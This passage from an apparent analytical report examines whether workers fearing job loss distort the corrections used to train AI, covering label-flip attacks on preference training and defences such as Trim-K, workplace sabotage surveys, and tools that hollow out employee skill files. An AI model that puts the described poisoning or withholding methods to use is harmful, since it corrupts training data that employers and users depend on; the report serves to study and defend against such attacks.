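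The method in *Q-OIL* treats corrections as suggestions. The robot gets a bonus for trying what the human did, but the bonus matters less as human takeovers become rare, so that success at the task decides what the robot learns. A two-armed robot trained this way put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in half of its trials, while a method that combined ordinary reinforcement learning with imitation never succeeded. Both approaches depend on a measure of success that doesn't come from the operator's movements. For an insurer, the nearest equivalent on many claims is the final repair bill.

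Even well-meant help can hide a lack of progress. In one experiment in *Mulligan* (2026), an operator took over in 85–96% of episodes. The success rate with her help rose to 95%, but the robot's performance on its own did not rise with it. In another experiment, operators helped from the start for 12 hours in total, and the robot never succeeded in more than 8% of tests, while a robot that trained without an operator for a similar number of steps reached 26%. Adding the operator after that second robot had begun to succeed gave a slightly better final result than leaving it alone (94% against 90%).

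### Training methods that resist false labels

If labels flip at random at a known rate ε, training can subtract the expected effect of the flips. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard formula for the corrected loss:

[(1 − ε) × loss with the recorded label − ε × loss with the reversed label] / (1 − 2ε)

In the example with 700 labels for A and 300 for B, the flip rate ε is 0.3. The corrected weight on A is (0.7 × 700 − 0.3 × 300) / 0.4, or 1,000, and the weight on B is zero. At a flip rate of 50%, the formula would divide by zero.

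The method of Wang and colleagues needs only an upper limit on the flip rate, which must be below half. In ordinary training, labels that contradict the model have the most influence, and false labels are often among them. Their method gives a label less weight the more it contradicts the model. With 40% of labels flipped, a Llama model trained this way reached a win rate of 85.6% on dialogue, as good as ordinary DPO without added flips. But the method can also discount a correct label that strongly contradicts the model, for instance one from an adjuster who knows about a building rule that nobody else has entered.

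Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, consider someone who deliberately chooses which labels to flip. They analyse a simple model that scores each output by a weighted sum of fixed features. In such a model, flipping a pair's label changes the pair's gradient (the direction and strength with which it pushes the weights) by an amount that the employer can calculate before training. Their method, Trim-K, works as follows:

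1. Set K to the largest number of labels that might be false.
2. Give each pair a score equal to the size of the change that flipping its label would cause. The more the two outputs' features differ, the higher the score.
3. Remove the K pairs with the highest scores, whether or not their labels look suspicious.
4. Train on the remaining pairs.

With N pairs and at most K false labels, the average gradient then differs from that of honest training by at most

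B + Kδ/(N − K).

Here δ is the highest score among the remaining pairs, and B is the error from discarding data, which would arise even if every label were honest. If training stays within a limited distance of the starting model, this also limits how far the final weights can be from honestly trained ones, no matter how long training continues.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 pairs have a score of 1 and the rest have 0.2. Without trimming, 100 false labels can shift the average gradient by up to 100 × 1/1,000, or 0.1. After trimming, they can shift it by only 100 × 0.2/900, or 0.022. But the paper's general limit on B is 0.12 in this example, so the guarantee alone doesn't show that trimming helps. Trimming lowers the worst case only if B is below 0.078, which requires the discarded pairs to teach the model much the same as the others.

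Yang and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in an experiment with 160,000 pairs. When they flipped the pairs with the highest scores, trimming cut the distance from the honestly trained model from 0.155 to 0.018, on a scale where zero means identical behaviour. Trimming helped much less against flips chosen to steer the model towards a particular target. Even combined with a penalty for moving far from the starting model, it reduced the distance only from 0.130 to 0.118. In further tests with fewer flips, the defence could do more damage than it prevented.

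### When the whole workforce has a stake

Trim-K's guarantee fails if more than K labels are false. If all twelve adjusters distort their corrections, K may have to cover most of the log, leaving little data for training. Kleine Buening and colleagues point out that research on corrupted preference data usually assumes that somebody has manipulated a limited fraction of the samples. That assumption may fit a public chatbot with a few hostile users better than a claims desk where everybody fears the same job cuts.

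The problem remains even if the insurer doesn't have to choose K. Suppose 700 of 1,000 comparisons favour the lower of two payouts. The log is the same whether the lower payout is right and 30% of the labels are false, or the higher one is right and 70% are false. Setting ε to 0.3 in the correction formula assumes the first case. If the second is true, the formula raises support for the wrong answer from 70% to 100%.

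Trimming could even favour shaded corrections over honest ones. If the model proposes $6,000, an honest correction to $10,000 differs more from the proposal than a shaded one to $7,000. If the features include the amount, the honest correction gets the higher score and Trim-K discards it first.

Influence functions estimate how much each label improves or worsens a model's performance. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) reports that they can detect labellers' biases in preference data. But the insurer would have to measure performance against labels it trusts, because if it used the adjusters' own log, honest corrections that contradicted the majority would look harmful.

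## Surveys and reported cases from workplaces

Experiments with altered labels measure how much damage false corrections do, but not how often workers make them. The figures that journalists quote most on resistance to AI at work come from surveys by Writer and Adaptavist, two companies that sell to employers. About a third of office workers in each survey admitted to resisting AI or keeping knowledge to themselves, but neither survey measured corrections.

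### What counts as sabotage

Writer, which sells AI software to large companies, surveyed 1,200 employees and 1,200 senior executives with the research firm Workplace Intelligence. Writer's *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026) reports that 29% of the employees, and 44% of those in Gen Z (roughly those born after 1996), admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy. All the employees had non-technical jobs and already used AI at work. They came from the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Australia, according to Writer's *The invisible crisis in enterprise AI* (2026).

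In these reports, "sabotage" covers a wide range of behaviour. *Gen Z workers are so fearful AI will take their job* (Angelo, 2026) lists several kinds, and ITPro's *How to prevent employees from sabotaging AI rollouts* and Futurism add others. Most of these behaviours would have little effect on a correction log.

| Act | Likely effect on a correction log |
|---|---|
| Entering company information into public AI tools | None |
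| Using AI tools that the employer hasn't approved | The worker's corrections never reach the log |
| Refusing to use AI tools | The worker makes no corrections |
| Skipping courses on AI or ignoring company guidelines | None directly |
| Tampering with performance metrics to make AI look worse | The system appears worse than it is |
| Deliberately producing poor work | The system learns bad answers, if the employer trains on that work |
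| Using poor AI output without fixing it | The same as withholding a correction, if the employer trains on what workers let stand |

Only the last three concern feedback or training data. Writer's survey of 800 American employees, conducted the year before in December 2024, gives an idea of how common they are. In that survey, 31% said they were sabotaging their company's AI strategy. According to Writer's *Generative AI adoption in the enterprise* (2025), 27% had entered company information into an unapproved AI tool, 20% were using tools their employer didn't permit, and 16% had known of an AI security leak without reporting it. About one in ten said they tampered with metrics, deliberately produced poor output, or refused AI tools or training. The wording leaves it unclear whether one in ten did each of these things or any of them.

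People who use unapproved tools may just want better AI. In the same survey, 35% of employees were paying for their own AI tools because their employer didn't provide the ones they wanted, and 90% said they were optimistic about their company's approach to AI. So at least two-thirds of the 31% who said they were sabotaging their company's AI strategy were also optimistic about it, which is hard to reconcile with the ordinary meaning of "sabotage".

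The 2026 figures have a similar problem. Writer reports that 35% of employees had entered proprietary information into public AI tools, which press reports list as sabotage, while 29% admitted to sabotage. At least some of the 35% therefore did not admit to sabotage.

### How many act out of fear for their jobs

In the earlier survey, Writer asked the self-declared saboteurs, "What are the main reasons you're working against your company's generative AI strategy?", and 28% said they didn't want AI to take over their job. ITPro reports that this figure was 30% in 2026, while 26% cited concerns about their own value and creativity and 20% cited extra work. Angelo adds that 28% were worried about security and 26% thought their company had carried out its strategy badly.

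The share of all employees who said they worked against AI to protect their jobs is therefore 30% of 29%, or about 9%. The figures from the year before also give about 9%.

At a claims desk with twelve adjusters, 9% is about one person. Suppose she lets every error pass and the others correct everything. In the earlier example of repeated retraining, the model's error rate settled at 4% when every adjuster corrected honestly. With her at the desk, it would settle at about 4.4%. This would hardly matter unless she was the only adjuster who handled boat claims, in which case the model would learn nothing about them. But the calculation may understate the problem, because perhaps few of the people Writer surveyed had heard that their employer would dismiss half their team once the AI system was good enough.

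A June 2026 Software Finder survey of 1,005 American workers found more resistance. *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that half described themselves as actively resisting new AI tools, and 45% gave fear of becoming replaceable as their reason for holding back. The survey also found that 13% had pretended to use an AI tool while doing the task by hand. This could damage a correction log even if the worker meant no harm to the system. If she approves the system's draft and then writes her own version elsewhere, the log contains an approval for a draft she never used.

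Employers may be encouraging this kind of concealment. Writer found that 60% of executives planned to lay off employees who can't or won't adopt AI, and 77% said that people who refuse to become proficient in it won't be considered for promotion or leadership. These threats make it risky to refuse openly, so some employees who would otherwise have refused may instead use the system every day and let its errors pass.

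### Knowledge kept from colleagues

Adaptavist, a technology consultancy, surveyed 4,000 office workers in the United Kingdom, the United States, Germany and Canada. Workplace Journal's *AI job fears driving knowledge hoarding in workplaces, report finds* (2025) reports that 35% were "gatekeeping" knowledge to protect their job security, and 38% were reluctant to train others in what they considered their strengths.

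These workers were withholding knowledge from other people, and AI may not have been the reason. Only about 20% of the sample said they were stressed about AI replacing them. Even if all of them withheld knowledge, another 15% of the sample did so without reporting such stress. Information Age nevertheless reported that more than a third were hoarding expertise because they feared AI would replace them. Workers kept knowledge to themselves long before AI, since a colleague who learns to do their job can also replace them.

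Still, the habit matters for corrections, because an adjuster who doesn't tell her colleagues about a local building rule probably won't type it into a comment box either. On a twelve-person desk, 35% would be about four people. If all four let every error pass, which goes well beyond what Adaptavist's respondents admitted to, the model's long-run error rate would be 6% instead of 4%. That would keep it above the insurer's 5% threshold and save all twelve jobs.

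In Adaptavist's follow-up survey of 2,500 workers, reported in *Tackling the AI-driven 'white-collar exodus'*, 52% said they regularly correct AI-generated work from colleagues, and 54% were concerned that AI could reduce the need for their role within five years. The published figures don't show whether the worried workers correct less carefully, and as little as 6% of the sample might belong to both groups. How threatened people appear also depends on the question. In the survey experiment by Cullen and colleagues, only about 6% expected AI to be able to do most of their job without oversight within five years, which is a much stronger claim than being concerned that AI could reduce the need for their role.

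### The terms workers ask for

Song and colleagues, who asked 61 professionals to share their expertise with either AI systems or other people, also asked which terms would make them more willing. Participants rated seven terms from 1 (much less willing) to 7 (much more willing), with 4 meaning no change:

- consent for particular users and purposes;
- the right to correct, restrict or withdraw a contribution later;
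- credit when somebody reuses it;
- payment;
- a ban on using it to evaluate the contributor's performance;
- oversight by a qualified professional when the stakes are high;
- a ban on using it as grounds for replacing workers.

Every term averaged above 4 in both groups, and the groups differed significantly on only two. Continuing control averaged 6.03 among people asked to share with AI and 5.26 among those asked to share with humans, while credit averaged 6.07 and 4.97, respectively. Protection against replacement mattered to both groups, which fits Adaptavist's finding that people also guard their knowledge from colleagues.

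The difference was clearer when participants described their concerns in their own words. Eight of the 30 people in the AI group mentioned worries about their employment, compared with one of the 31 in the other group. One participant wanted formal commitments that automated systems would not replace human roles or evaluate performance. Another wanted permission that could "be revoked at any time", and a third wanted to be notified whenever somebody used her contribution so she could correct outdated information.

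Participants didn't have to choose between terms, so they could rate all of them highly without giving anything up. A worker who gives both credit and payment a 6 hasn't said how much pay she would give up for credit. The ratings also measure people's willingness to contribute, not the quality of their contributions.

Some of these terms would make corrections harder to check. If an employer can't use corrections to evaluate the people who made them, it can't pay for accuracy or dismiss anyone for approving errors on purpose. It could compromise by promising to use audit results only for bonuses, but then it could no longer threaten dismissal. Some participants also wanted to stay anonymous. An outside auditor could hold the list of names, so that the employer could pay people for accurate corrections without seeing who made which.

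### Skill files and the tool that empties them

In late March 2026, Zhou Tianyi, a 24-year-old researcher in Shanghai, released a free program called colleague.skill. It uses a team's messages and documents from workplace apps to build an AI agent that can write weekly reports and review code. Within days, nearly 15,000 people had bookmarked it on the code-sharing site GitHub. Caixin's *How AI Is Mining Worker Data to Reshape the Labor Market* (2026) reports that Zhou wanted to preserve his team's memory and was uncomfortable when others began using the program to "refine" their colleagues into software.

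Within a week, Deng Xiaoxian, an AI product manager, had published a program in response, called anti-distillation.skill. She told Work in China's *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics* that she objected to turning people into a skill file, taking their jobs and keeping the file at work forever without pay. Employees whose company asks them to write down how they work can run the document through her program before handing it in. According to Caixin, the program replaces the important insights with "correct but useless nonsense" and saves the real ones for the employee. It drew more than 4 million views. Another program, keep-a-hand.skill, helps workers identify their hardest-to-replace skills so they can keep those to themselves and hand over only standard procedures.

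This form of withholding is unusually hard to detect. Suppose an adjuster's notes say that houses in one district need fire-resistant cladding, which adds $4,000 to a repair. With the specifics removed, the notes might say that adjusters should always consider local regulations. A manager who checks this version for mistakes won't find any. To discover that something is missing, he would have to give it to an AI system and test whether the system handles claims from that district any better.

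An employee who writes her own skill file also has more influence than one of a thousand people correcting the same system, because if the company builds an agent from her notes alone, she decides how good it will be.

The tools exist and attracted wide interest, but 4 million views don't show how many employees handed in emptied documents. It is also unclear how many companies ask for the documents at all. In *Anti-distill Skill*, kokimemo, who made another such tool, writes that major technology firms now universally require them, which is a strong claim from someone promoting a remedy. *When workers become 'skills'* refers to Chinese firms that reportedly trained AI workers on former staff's chats and documents, but it relies on Caixin for this, so it isn't independent confirmation.

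Caixin describes a student, Xu Kejia, whose internship at a large Chinese technology company was officially about writing animation scripts. Her real task was to teach an AI system to write more like a human, which often took longer than writing the script herself. She said the people who train AI might make themselves obsolete. A software engineer at a cloud company in Seattle said his team had put its experience into AI skills for reviewing code. Neither account mentions anyone holding anything back.

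### Meta's recordings of its own staff

In April 2026, Meta recorded its employees at work to train AI agents to operate computers. Computing's *'Very dystopian': Meta to track employee keystrokes to train AI systems* describes software called the Model Capability Initiative, which logged mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work applications and took occasional screenshots. Meta said it needed real examples of how people use computers to train its models. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that Meta installed the software on US employees' computers, and that the monitoring and a new round of layoffs had made workers anxious.

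In May, Meta employees left flyers in meeting rooms and bathrooms at several American offices, calling the company's tracking software an "Employee Data Extraction Factory". The flyers asked people to sign a petition and cited the law that protects workers who organise for better conditions, according to The Next Web (2026). By early June the petition had more than 1,500 signatures. *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026) reports that Meta then let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption.

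Later that month, Meta paused the programme because it had let the whole company see sensitive data (Washenko, 2026, *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*). In September, *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (Business Standard, 2026) described it as suspended. Meta had assured employees that it would use the data only for training. The leak shows that keeping such a promise depends on the company's security as well as its intentions.

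None of these reports describes employees faking clicks to mislead the model. That would have been a lot of work, because they needed the same clicks to do their jobs. When workers correct an AI system, however, approving a wrong answer is usually quicker than fixing it.

The pause button is a useful compromise for an employer worried about the quality of its data. Meta could see when an employee had stopped the recording, so it knew which data was missing. An insurer that sees an approved claim can't tell whether the adjuster agreed with the model or withheld a correction. If adjusters could mark a claim as "no feedback", some might choose that over a false approval. The remaining data could still be misleading if adjusters used the option mostly on claims that required the most skill, but the insurer would at least know which claims lacked feedback.

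### Raters at Google and call handlers in Australia

Google's contract raters are more like correctors than Meta's employees are, because they judge the answers of AI products that people already use. In September 2025, WIRED reported that more than 200 contractors who worked on Google's AI products, many through the company GlobalLogic, had lost their jobs. Some raters feared that they were training their replacement. Internal documents seen by WIRED supported that fear, suggesting that GlobalLogic was using the raters' work to train a system to rate answers automatically.

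The layoffs happened during a dispute over pay and working conditions, so they don't prove that an automatic rater had taken over the work. WIRED reported on how the company treated the raters, not on whether they had given false ratings. In such a large workforce, pressure to work quickly would be a more likely cause of bad ratings than raters trying to save their jobs.

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia misjudged its AI system in 2025. In July it announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced the number of calls. The Finance Sector Union said that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologised and reversed the cuts, admitting that it had not adequately considered all the relevant business factors and that the jobs were not redundant.

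This case supports the argument's claim that employers sometimes cut jobs based on a poor measure of how well a system works. Workers who expect this have more reason to document errors instead of letting them pass, as the union documented the workload. Nothing in the case suggests that staff gave the bot bad feedback.

### Terms that employers have accepted

Some employers have agreed to compensate workers who lose their jobs to technology. In 2023, the Culinary Workers Union won five-year contracts with the largest casino companies in Las Vegas that provide $2,000 in severance for each year of service if technology or AI eliminates a worker's job. Someone with ten years of service would get $20,000, as much as the claims adjuster in the first example would lose with her job.

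Severance like this works somewhat like a completion payment, but the employer pays it when a job ends, so it doesn't have to decide when an AI system has finished learning or who taught it. The two sides may still disagree about whether technology was why the job ended. Severance also removes only the incentive to make the system worse, and doesn't give the worker a reason to spend five extra minutes on a difficult correction.

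Payment for training data has been harder to agree on. The Writers Guild of America's 2023 contract with Hollywood studios limited how studios could use AI in writing, but it didn't settle whether they could train AI on writers' scripts, and only preserved the guild's right to argue that they couldn't. In China, some experts have proposed "data dividends", which would give workers a share of the value that companies get from their skills. Caixin reports that workers' existing rights are hard to enforce mainly because it is extremely difficult to prove that a company trained a model on a particular employee's data. A dividend would have the same problem unless employers kept records that workers could inspect.

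Meta's exemption is a limit on use that the company accepted under pressure. It came from a memo, not a negotiated contract, so employees had to trust Meta to keep it.

Courts can also make promises more credible. Caixin reports that a Hangzhou court ruled against an employer in a dispute over a 40% pay cut and a dismissal that the employer had justified by its use of AI. The worker received 261,000 yuan, about $38,300. Shan Qidi, a Chinese lawyer, told the magazine that adopting AI isn't the kind of major change in circumstances that lets an employer alter or end a contract. Another lawyer, Song Xiaoran, said companies need explicit permission to train AI on employees' data because such training goes beyond normal personnel management. If courts consistently rule as the Hangzhou court did, an adjuster has less to lose from a better model and doesn't have to rely on her employer's word, though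 she may still have to go to court to get the money.

None of these terms depends on how well anyone corrects an AI system. They show that employers can accept severance pay and limits on data use, but not that either leads to better corrections.

### The evidence that would settle the question

Fear of replacement is common in these surveys and cases. Many workers also say they hold back knowledge, and some have built tools to help others do it. But no survey or case described here documents distorted corrections that measurably harmed a deployed model. The reports from Meta and GlobalLogic describe people who had reason to resent training AI, but neither measures how any resentment affected the data. The method of withholding used in anti-distillation.skill is public, but there is no public information about its effect on any company's AI system.

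This absence is weaker evidence of honesty than it may seem. An employer without an audit set can't tell whether workers are withholding corrections or the model has improved. An employer that discovers the problem has little reason to publicise it, since it would have to admit that its AI system was unreliable and that its staff didn't trust their employer. Workers who deliberately let errors pass have even less reason to speak up. Newspapers therefore mostly report cases in which people resisted openly.

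An employer could gather better evidence from its own records. Suppose an insurer audits 500 approved claims from the month before it announces job cuts and another 500 from the month after. If the number with errors rises from about 5 (1%) to about 25 (5%), the increase is too large to attribute to chance. The insurer would also have to check that the adjusters' workload and the mix of claims had stayed the same. It could compare the team with a similar one where it planned no cuts. It could also retrain the model separately on the original and audited labels to measure how much the missing corrections had reduced its accuracy.
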